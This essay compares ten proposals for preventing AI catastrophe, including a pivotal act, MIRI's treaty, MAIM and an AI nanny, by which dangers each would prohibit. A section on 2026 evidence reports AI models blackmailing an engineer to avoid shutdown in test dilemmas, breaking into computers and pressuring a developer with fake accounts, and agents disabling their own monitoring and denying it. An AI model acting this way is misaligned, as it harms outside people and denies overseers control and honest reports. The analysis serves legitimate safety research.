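The AI Nanny column is based only on the nanny's seven preprogrammed goals. None of them mentions weapons or rival AI projects, but the goal of stopping technologies that threaten the nanny's work implicitly covers both. Earlier in the essay, Goertzel warns that AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology could "run amok", and he imagines a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people joining forces with terrorists. If those passages counted, the nanny would get an N for both uncontrolled superintelligence and weapons.

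Goertzel's nanny gets an I for space races because colonies beyond its reach could build what it forbids on Earth. It gets a dash for extreme suffering because its goals mention only human disease and human death. Its seven I's reflect its enormous power more than Goertzel's particular worries, because many things could threaten its work and it must stop them all.

A seizure of power here means a takeover by a group smaller than a state, since a state's bid to dominate the world counts as a rival AI project. MAIM gets a dash for seizures of power because foreign threats would not stop a general who used robot soldiers to take control at home. Bostrom gets an N because his list mentions an elite or a single person as well as a state.

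A proposal gets a dash for a danger it leaves for later, as the pivotal act does for space and digital minds. Irreversible choices are an exception, because delay is itself a remedy for them. MIRI's treaty gets an O for weapons and for seizures of power because Scher and colleagues argue that the halt would itself reduce AI misuse and keep a few people from controlling a superintelligence. The pivotal act would get an N for weapons if Bensinger's single remark about bioweapons counted as part of the plan.

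A ban on rival projects would end the race between them, so the pivotal act and the treaty get an I for arms races. The row on harmful competition leaves that race out to avoid counting it twice. Paretotopia gets an N for war because defensive stability depends on verified limits on offensive weapons. MAIM gets an O because it lets states compete in military AI and relies on threats and communication to keep the peace. The suffering-focused methods also get an O, since simulating a war instead of fighting it makes conflict less harmful but doesn't forbid it.

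MAIM gets an I for irreversible choices because it has to prevent one kind of lock-in, a lasting monopoly on power. Buterin wants open-source developers to lead the merging of brains with computers, but who leads it doesn't affect whether anyone can undo it, so d/acc gets a dash.

Existential security is coded I for extreme suffering because a world of permanent misery would be an unrecoverable dystopia. This code is generous, since Ord's definition would not cover a wonderful future in which one being in ten billion suffered terribly.

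### Counting with and without the implied items

| Danger | Named | Named or implied | Other means | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence no one controls | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2. Rival AI projects | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3. Mass-destruction weapons in many hands | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4. Arms races and war between major powers | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 5. Seizure of power by a small group | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
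| 6. Early choices that cannot be undone | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 7. Races to claim space | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 8. Competition against what people value | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 9. Extreme suffering | 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 10. Abuse by the enforcer | 2 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

No prohibition appears in all ten proposals by either count. By both counts, the most common prohibition is against uncontrolled superintelligence, and the four least common are against irreversible choices, harmful competition, extreme suffering and abuse by the enforcer.

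Other conclusions depend on whether implied prohibitions are counted. Only three of the ten proposals explicitly prohibit arms races or great-power war, but six do if implied prohibitions are included. Including them also makes this the second most common prohibition, replacing weapons in many hands.

Two pairs among the ten columns also aren't independent. MIRI is behind both the pivotal act and the treaty, and MacAskill helped to write both the viatopia proposal and the grand challenges. If each pair counts as one proposal, with the stronger of its two codes for each danger, four of the remaining eight proposals name uncontrolled superintelligence and four name weapons in many hands, so uncontrolled superintelligence no longer leads among named dangers. It still leads when implied dangers are included, with six of the eight proposals, against five each for weapons and war. The same four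 dangers remain at the bottom on that count.

### Does every proposal forbid uncontrolled superintelligence?

Six of the ten proposals explicitly forbid a superintelligence that nobody controls. Neither the goals of Goertzel's nanny nor Bostrom's 2005 list mentions such an AI, but the nanny would have to stop it to do its job, and so would Bostrom's singleton, unless the AI was itself the singleton.

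Drexler relies mainly on dividing work among many AI systems that check one another, and Buterin on better defenses. Each also has a fallback that resembles a prohibition. Drexler's order would search for AI systems that had escaped human control, and Buterin would let international bodies switch off most of the world's AI chips for a year or two. A ban on uncontrolled superintelligence is common to all ten proposals only if these measures count as implied prohibitions.

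All ten proposals offer some protection against uncontrolled superintelligence, war between major powers, and abuse by the enforcer. The protection against abuse by the enforcer is the most surprising, because seven of the proposals don't prohibit it. They rely on something else, such as dividing power among several bodies or trusting a small group to hand it over.

### Three bans with the same name

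A politician who promises to "ban superintelligence" could mean any of three bans. The narrowest would cover only AI that is out of control, such as one that escapes from a laboratory and copies itself into data centers around the world. A ban on rivals' AI would also cover a superintelligence that a foreign government builds and that obeys it perfectly. The broadest would cover any superintelligence, including a perfectly obedient one built by one's own government.

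The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons but bars other countries from getting them, which resembles a ban on rivals. The first article of MIRI's draft borrows from that treaty but goes further, because every member promises not to develop superintelligence "by any means". The draft also aims to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

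The pivotal act bans uncontrolled AI and rivals' AI, but carrying it out requires someone to build a powerful AI first. An entry on LessWrong uses the analogy of a deck of cards, in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are catastrophic ones. A joker that kept anyone from ever drawing an ace would change history, but the entry calls it "not necessarily good". A permanent ban on all superintelligence would be that joker. MIRI's treaty is closer to a temporary ban, since its preamble refers to "present conditions" and its drafters suggest how the ban could end.

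Goertzel's nanny would itself be a superintelligence. It would forbid all others for up to 200 years and then hand over to another superintelligence. Bostrom's 2005 list contains none of the three bans. The closest item concerns a state or an elite with superintelligence, but the danger there is how the owners use their lead, for example to take an enormous share of the world's resources.

Under MAIM, each state uses threats to enforce a ban on its rivals' AI. Because every state is some other state's rival, no state could make a bid for dominance if all the threats worked, and the result would be close to a general ban. That ban would last until the great powers agreed to build superintelligence together under supervision.

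The other five proposals accept, at least in principle, superintelligence that people control. Buterin and the grand challenges paper also prefer several developers to one. Someone who supports only the ban on uncontrolled AI could therefore oppose MIRI's treaty and still be as worried about extinction as its supporters.

Inspectors would also need different evidence for each ban. To enforce a ban on uncontrolled AI, they would have to judge whether people control a given system, which researchers can't yet do reliably. To enforce a ban on rivals, they would have to know who is behind a project. MIRI's ban on all superintelligence is the broadest of the three but would require the least judgment, because inspectors could count chips and measure training runs.

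### Dangers that only some lists contain

The proposals differ most clearly on extreme suffering. Only the grand challenges and the suffering-focused list name it, and seven proposals don't mention it. Only Bostrom names competition that selects against what people value. MacAskill takes that danger seriously in both of his proposals but would address it through agreements and better institutions. The suffering-focused researchers arrive at the same danger through their concern about space, because settlers who stopped to protect digital minds would fall behind those who didn't.

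Only existential security names irreversible choices in general as something to prevent. Several other proposals only buy time for such choices.

Bostrom, MacAskill and Moorhouse, and the suffering-focused researchers all include space races and seizures of power by a small group in their lists of what to prevent. Their reasons for opposing space races differ, since Bostrom fears that settlers would waste resources, while the suffering-focused researchers fear that settlers would create victims. Drexler would try to make sharing space more attractive than fighting over it.

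The proposals split almost evenly on whether to prohibit rival AI projects. The pivotal act, the treaty and MAIM explicitly identify them as something to prevent, and the singleton and the nanny would have to stop them. Drexler's proposal aims to make racing less attractive. The remaining four do not prohibit a second project as such, and d/acc includes competing developers as part of the defense.

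Some items fit none of the ten rows. Bostrom's 2019 paper covers damage that billions of people do together, for example by overheating a planet that warms too easily, and accidents that scientists would cause even if they coordinated well. Goertzel's nanny has to help abolish disease. The grand challenges include damage to public reasoning, and Buterin also wants to prevent this, using tools such as Community Notes. Adding rows for these items would make the proposals look even less alike.

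### Where one proposal needs what another forbids

The proposals differ most sharply over whether to allow one project a decisive lead. A pivotal act requires such a lead, because the first careful group must be strong enough to stop everyone else. MAIM is meant to prevent one. A laboratory's secret preparations for a pivotal act would look to foreign governments exactly like a bid for dominance, and under MAIM they would sabotage the project. The grand challenges would also forbid an AI to help any small group take control of the world, even one with good intentions.

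Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, point out that using an American AI to stop a Chinese one could be an act of war under international law. Deliberately building such an AI might provoke a preemptive nuclear strike, and even the intention to build one might attract the attention of secret services. They also warn that if researchers publicly advised the first developers to take over the world, governments might treat the AI as a cyberweapon, and the researchers might then be unable to share their safety work openly.

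A pivotal act might use the kind of weapon that other proposals are meant to prevent. In Yudkowsky's usual illustration, self-replicating nanomachines melt the world's AI chips. Bostrom's singleton is supposed to prevent arms races in nanotechnology, and no government could be sure that machines able to destroy every chip would destroy only chips.

The proposals also conflict over whether to have a strong central enforcer. Goertzel's AI nanny is the kind of central protector that Buterin considers one of the main dangers. The two plans are hard to combine, because a town that could defend itself against any outside power could also defend itself against the nanny.

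The proposals also conflict over secrecy. MIRI's plan for a pivotal act needs a project with tight security, while its treaty would send American and Chinese inspectors into every large data center. MAIM is compatible with security against criminals, but a project that no foreign power could observe or disable would undermine it.

Plans based on defense also need AI progress that a ban would stop. Drexler expects advanced AI to design defenses and help inspect weapons, and Buterin wants AI to find software flaws before attackers do. The treaty would let people use existing models for such work but would forbid much better general ones. Scher and colleagues answer that defense will not be enough. Even if people could eventually secure every important computer, AI might be able to attack before they finished, and superintelligence could bring new threats, such as unfamiliar methods of psychological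 manipulation.

Their argument against relying on defense alone is serious, but it doesn't show that a ban leaves defenders better off, because attackers could also keep using existing models. A compromise might allow narrow AI for tasks such as proving software correct, and the treaty already allows uses well short of superintelligence. Drexler's vast automated factories would be harder to reconcile with the treaty, because they may need AI far beyond what it permits.

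The proposals for space conflict with each other most directly in the long run. Drexler's bargain works because expansion gives everyone so much that fighting isn't worth the risk. A suffering-focused order might delay or forbid that expansion, which would reduce or eliminate the gains that were supposed to keep the peace.

### Two earlier surveys

Two earlier surveys also compared ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, but neither started from a list of dangers. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, grouped responses by method into measures for society, such as regulation; outside constraints on an AI, such as confining it to an isolated computer; and features of its design, such as a way to learn human values. The survey concentrated on AGI that does harm its owners never intended, and mostly left out owners who use it to seize power.

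Their most important point for a stabilizing order, which they call frequently forgotten, is that a solution that makes some AGIs safe must also ensure that most or nearly all of the others are safe, or keep them from doing considerable harm. They apply this to proposals for AI systems that police one another, which can stop a single rogue system but fail if most of the systems share the same flaw. The objection applies to Drexler's competing checkers and to Buterin's hope that many developers will balance one another.

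Sotala and Yampolskiy's explanation of human values comes close to a list of prohibitions. They want to guarantee three basics that they think the vast majority of people would accept: avoiding unnecessary suffering, preserving humanity and forbidding forced changes to people's brains. Most of the ten proposals would protect humanity's survival, but only two mention extreme suffering. The table has no separate row for forced brain changes, though a regime could use them to make its rule permanent. If Sotala and Yampolskiy are right that most people would accept all three basics, popular agreement does little to explain which prohibitions the proposals share.

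Turchin and colleagues sorted worldwide solutions by how many advanced AI systems would exist: none, one that prevents all others, or many that keep one another in check. People could also become part of the AI, for example through brain implants.

MIRI's treaty belongs with the first of these solutions, while the nanny and the pivotal act belong with the second. Buterin starts with many systems and hopes that people will eventually merge with them. The survey listed a "semi-stable" cold war between two AI powers six years before Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed MAIM. Ord's plan, the grand challenges and the suffering-focused list have no natural place in this scheme, because the number of AI systems doesn't determine who owns the asteroids or whether a digital mind can suffer.

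The survey shows how hard it is to avoid an enforcer. Three of its five preferred approaches could lead to "AI police" that look for dangerous systems. According to the survey, people who became part of an AI would also need such police, in case a stronger AI arose that no longer needed humans. Even a world without advanced AI would need an agency able to use force against secret laboratories, which the survey compares to a world government. This supports the finding that every proposal has to deal with abuse by the enforcer, although the survey says little about who would control the police.

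Both surveys rejected the kind of ban that MIRI and others now propose. Turchin and colleagues considered it unethical, because people would lose the benefits of AI, and ineffective, because the pressure to build AI was too strong. Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation but found no case of the world permanently giving up a general technology with many uses. Japan, for example, gave up firearms in the 1600s but was using them again by the Second World War.

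The draft treaty and the bill in the US Congress show that the politics have changed since then, but the historical objection still applies. Scher and colleagues cite the international protocol against blinding laser weapons as a precedent for stopping a technology early. Those lasers had one cruel purpose, and armies had other weapons. Superintelligence might cure diseases as well as win wars, so the protocol is weak evidence that governments would give it up. But MIRI's draft is less restrictive than what the surveys rejected. It leaves existing AI in use, and its drafters intend the ban to end once people can build superintelligence safely.

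## Why the lists differ

Turchin's survey and MIRI's treaty reach opposite conclusions about a ban partly because they rest on different beliefs about how dangerous AI is and what could stop it. Such beliefs explain many of the differences between the lists. Others come from what an author values or how long the proposed order has to last.

### How hard alignment is, and how fast AI improves

Someone who expects alignment to fail by default, and AI to go from harmless to unstoppable in a few months, should want a very short list of things to prevent. On this view, one careless project would kill everyone, so the order must stop uncontrolled superintelligence and every project that might build it. Other problems matter only if people survive. The pivotal act and MIRI's treaty fit this description closely.

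Someone who thinks alignment will probably succeed should want a longer list, because the people who control a superintelligence could still misuse it. MacAskill and Moorhouse are an example. Gradual AI progress makes prohibitions less urgent because it gives defenses and checks time to accumulate. Christiano, Buterin and Drexler all rely on having that time.

MAIM and Goertzel's proposal don't fit the pattern. MAIM would stop rival projects even if alignment were easy, because a perfectly obedient American superintelligence would still alarm China. Goertzel thought people could build a safe AI nanny, but it would still have to block every rival.

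### Evidence on alignment from 2026

Much of the dispute about alignment is over whether good behavior trained in one setting carries over to others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on older versions of Anthropic's Claude by putting them in fictional dilemmas where an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered this only to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and adding more examples lowered it to about 1 percent. Training on conversations in which the AI gave thoughtful advice to a user facing the dilemma worked just as well with a twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on advice also did better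 on a separate assessment of its conduct.

Training a model on close copies of a test can hide a problem from an inspector who sees only the test results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Lindsey (2026), who studies what happens inside AI models at Anthropic, is less encouraging about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss a plan to do something forbidden. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical alignment training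 can adopt different values, depending on earlier training on documents about how they should behave. That earlier training is a useful tool for developers, but the finding also means that good examples don't by themselves determine which values a model learns.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that an AI able to do alignment research would be too dangerous, while Christiano expected such help to arrive early. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This supports Christiano, but only for failures that a benchmark can measure, and nobody has a benchmark for mistakes that would fool the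 people who grade the answers.

Claude models also broke into other organizations' computers in four incidents during security tests. The testers had told the models that the test environment was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

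The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The models in all these tests ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, which makes the break-ins less surprising but doesn't explain why a model would go beyond its task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security and two flaws in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

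AI agents at OpenAI weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and one later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the company did not consider these its most severe incidents.

People noticed these failures and could investigate them, as someone who expects gradual progress would predict. But Yudkowsky's argument is about systems that people can no longer check or stop. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, called most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

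It is also unclear how far to trust the improvements. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved them, or they may have recognized they were being tested. The 2026 evidence shows that some alignment training carries over to new situations, but that developers can't easily tell when it has. That is a bigger problem for Amodei's plan, which relies on testing each model, than for MIRI's, which limits computing power.

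### Whether defense can keep up

An author who expects defenders to win has little reason to propose bans. Buterin is the clearest example, since d/acc has no "named" or "implied" entry in the table. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis leads to many bans, because some weapons may be much easier to invent than the defenses against them.

Drexler is about as hopeful about defense as Buterin but still lists weapons and war as things to prevent. His optimism depends on a prohibition, because the interceptors he describes beat attack drones only if a treaty limits the drones.

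Whether people expect defense to succeed also depends on the field. AI helped both attackers and defenders of computers in 2026, but that is little evidence about engineered diseases. Someone could reasonably expect secure software within a decade but no protection for crops against mirror life, and so would leave hacking tools legal and ban mirror organisms. Scher and colleagues could also accept that defenders will eventually win and still want a ban until then.

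### How many people could cause a catastrophe

Suppose five governments could each destroy civilization, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The total risk is about 0.5 percent a year. If instead 50,000 small groups could each destroy civilization, and each is a hundred times less likely to do so, the total risk is about 39 percent a year (1 − 0.99999^50,000).

If only a few governments need watching, an order can concentrate on arms races and rival projects, and it can rely on threats or treaties. MAIM's deterrence is meant for this situation. An order that also has to deal with smaller groups needs policing or very good defenses, because some of those groups won't care about threats. Bostrom's freedom tags and MAIM's separate program against terrorists address this problem.

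MIRI expects better algorithms to turn the first world into the second, which is why its treaty restricts research as well as chips.

Buterin also fears a world of many attackers, but he rejects the surveillance that Bostrom considers. The number of dangerous actors explains what an order must address, but an author's remedy depends on how much they trust defenses and enforcers.

### When the enforcer is the greater danger

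If an enforcer is more dangerous than the things it prevents, the list should be short and the enforcer weak. Nozick's small state and Buterin's d/acc fit this reasoning well. Yet people who fear the enforcer seldom list abuse by it as something to prevent. Goertzel and MIRI's drafters do list it, because they would create powerful enforcers and have to restrain them, while Buterin would rather not create one.

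MacAskill and Moorhouse are an exception, because they fear concentrated power but still have one of the longest lists. They try to keep enforcement from concentrating power by dividing it among many institutions.

Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to create a world authority. Suppose the authority would cut the risk of extinction from 20 percent to 5 percent but would have a 10 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. It is worth having only if tyranny is less than 1.5 times as bad as extinction. Many people would accept that risk, but not someone who expects the tyrant to torment digital minds for a billion years.

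### Can good values survive competition?

Even if no enforcer abused its power and no AI escaped, competition might erode what people care about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in a 2025 talk whether goodness can compete. He thinks biological humans clearly won't be able to compete as workers once the technology is good enough. But their values might still do well, much as a parent's concern for a child can direct a hired guard's work. People could have their AI systems earn money and fight wars for them, and decide what to do with the proceeds.

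Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about avoiding wasteful competition, such as the space race Bostrom feared, because everyone involved would gain from an agreement to slow down. He is more worried that some values could have a built-in advantage.

The strategy-stealing assumption, a term from Christiano, holds roughly that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategies work for others. For example, an AI that wants to fill the galaxies with happy people and one that wants to fill them with paperclips would gather energy, build defenses and expand in the same way, and would differ only in what they finally made.

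Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. His main example is a "locust-like" value system, whose only aim is to grow and consume as fast as possible. Agents with these values might burn a whole galaxy to travel 1 percent faster to the next one, arriving about 10,000 years earlier on a journey that takes other settlers a million years. Nobody who wanted to use the galaxy for something, even paperclips, could copy this strategy without destroying what they were competing for.

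Bargaining with locusts fails for the same reason. The paperclip maker would accept a deal to slow down, because it would have more material left for paperclips. Locusts would gain nothing from the deal, because they want to burn the galaxy. The abundance Drexler describes wouldn't persuade them to share, and if others held back to set a good example, the locusts would only win faster. Agents with good values might also be handicapped by refusing to lie, stopping to think before they act, or having fragile human bodies to protect.

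The usual remedy is to stop such competitors before they become powerful. An order might forbid creating agents with locust-like values, or limit space settlement, reproduction, technological progress and the buildup of weapons. Carlsmith finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so they could not overthrow him. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of such control, at least over locust-like values.

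One commenter on the talk thought it about 80 percent likely that defenders have the advantage in space, because whoever reaches a place first can guard it with few resources. Ignoring the locusts would then lose about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation, which is still an enormous loss. A defender's advantage would also protect any galaxy the locusts reached first. A listener suggested banning only locusts and leaving everyone else free. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if the range of dangerous values was narrow, but he expects competition to gradually push agents toward seeking power for its own sake, so a ban would have to specify how much power-seeking is too much.

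People who share this worry can be expected to list harmful competition and races for space, as Bostrom did in 2005. Hanson's model of the space race inspired much of the concern, but he would rather risk unconstrained competition than an eternal long reflection.

### Losing influence when nobody breaks a rule

Another listener objected that markets reward companies for giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve people in proportion to their money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how people might lose that money, and most of their other influence, without a coup or an AI rebellion.

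Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Labor receives about 60 percent of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI takes over the work, this dependence ends. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

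People might not notice their share of income shrinking, because they could still be getting richer. Suppose they receive all income at first, and their income then grows by 3 percent a year while the whole economy grows by 30 percent. After 20 years they would be 80 percent richer but would receive less than 1 percent of all income. In a worse version, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities.

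An order would struggle to define what to forbid in gradual disempowerment, because each step is legal and usually sensible. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it, and that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions is not enough. The lack of an obvious culprit may help explain why only Bostrom lists harmful competition as something to prevent.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by bringing hostile governments to office or leaving companies without customers. However, the process Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require fast progress, and it could resume after an interruption as long as AI again became cheaper and better than human workers.

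### What people value

The lists would still differ somewhat even if everyone agreed completely about the dangers. As the disaster-shelter example showed, two people with the same forecasts can disagree about whether a policy does good if they weigh suffering differently. Someone who gives suffering more weight should put extreme suffering near the top of the list, as the suffering-focused proposals do. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't put suffering first, but they also include extreme suffering among their grand challenges. Believing that digital minds might be able to suffer and might exist in huge numbers is enough reason to include it.

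People also disagree about whether more resources are always better to have. Drexler's bargain appeals most to people who would gain little from a second galaxy. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible has more reason to fight over that galaxy and to fear that others will.

Yudkowsky is an exception. He plainly cares about the distant future, since he defined a pivotal act by its effects a billion years later, but his plan contains no rule about space.

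### How much is left for later

In the comparison table, 29 of the 100 entries are dashes, which mark missing items. The pivotal act, the ban treaties and MAIM, which are all stopgaps until researchers or governments are ready for something else, account for 12 of the dashes. Existential security and the grand challenges, the plans with the longest horizons, have one each. Differences in time horizon therefore explain a large share of the missing items, but not all of them, since Buterin's program has no end date and still has five dashes.

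Imagining that the same order had to last a thousand years is one way to separate scope from the other causes. MIRI would presumably have to add rules on space and digital minds, so those gaps come from scope. The suffering-focused list would still give low priority to preventing a plague that killed everyone, because that gap comes from values. The grand challenges would still allow several AI developers, because MacAskill and Moorhouse think a single project would concentrate too much power. Strong evidence that each extra project made extinction much more likely might change their minds, so that gap comes from a belief about danger.

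### Yudkowsky and Ord

Yudkowsky's pivotal act and Ord's existential security have the same code on only two of the ten dangers, uncontrolled superintelligence and abuse by the enforcer. Yet the two men seem to want much the same thing: a long and good future, no permanent decisions made in a hurry, and a safe period in which people can think.

Most of the difference comes from one number, the risk from unaligned AI. Ord puts that risk at 1 in 10 and the total existential risk at 1 in 6, which implies about 7 percent for all other risks combined, if the risks are independent. The table shows humanity's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe with Ord's figures and with the AI risk raised to 95 percent, an invented figure closer to Yudkowsky's view.

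| What people do | AI risk of 10% | AI risk of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 83% | 4.6% |
| Remove every risk except AI | 90% | 5.0% |
| Remove only the risk from AI | 93% | 93% |

By Ord's figures, work on pandemics and other dangers achieves almost as much as work on AI. With the higher figure, work on the other dangers achieves almost nothing, so a list with one item makes sense.

The remaining differences come from scope, since Yudkowsky wants to end an emergency, while Ord wants humanity to stay safe for as long as it exists. Making the period after a pivotal act last for centuries would also require preventing most of what Ord lists, because a plague or a dictatorship could end it.

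### Hendrycks and Drexler

MAIM and Paretotopia have the same code on five dangers, and both keep the great powers independent. Hendrycks and Drexler also agree that a race to superintelligence could end in disaster for everyone. They disagree about what a lead in AI would bring. Hendrycks thinks a lead of a few months might be enough for lasting dominance, so rivals must be able to stop whoever is ahead. Drexler thinks no government can be confident of winning, so leaders who understand the risk may prefer to share the gains.

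The lists also differ because MAIM is meant partly to keep any one country from getting a perfect missile defense, while Drexler wants strong defenses for everyone. An interceptor that might frighten rivals if only one country had it could reassure them if every country did.

The plans might work in sequence, since Hendrycks hopes MAIM will hold for some years and Drexler expects his defenses to come late. But the transition would be awkward because Drexler expects secure software to arrive first, and it would protect data centers from hacking. States still relying on MAIM would lose their mildest form of sabotage and have only physical attacks left. They would therefore need trustworthy inspections before the software became widespread, but Drexler expects the inspections to depend on that software.

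### Which differences evidence could settle

Some of these disputes should narrow within a few years. Researchers can measure how much AI speeds up AI research, and METR's finding about Anthropic is already evidence against a slow and comfortable transition. They can also track how much computing power a dangerous ability requires, to estimate how many groups could soon have it. Records of attacks on organizations that adopt verified software would test Buterin's hopes better than any simulated network without defenders.

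Evidence on alignment is less conclusive. Researchers could choose a training method, apply it to a more capable model, and check how the model behaves in situations it can't distinguish from real work. Repeated failures would strengthen the case for a ban and repeated successes would weaken it, though successes would not satisfy someone who expects a superintelligence to differ from every model that people could safely test.

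Historians can study how past governments used surveillance, but none of those governments had robot soldiers. Nobody will be able to observe a war between star systems before the rules for settling those systems have to be written. A good theory of consciousness might show whether digital minds can suffer, but no experiment can show how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering.

When a proposal leaves a question out because it is outside the proposal's scope, filling the gap requires no new evidence. For example, MIRI could say now who should decide about space once its ban ends, and Hendrycks could say what inspectors would have to see before states gave up the threat of sabotage.
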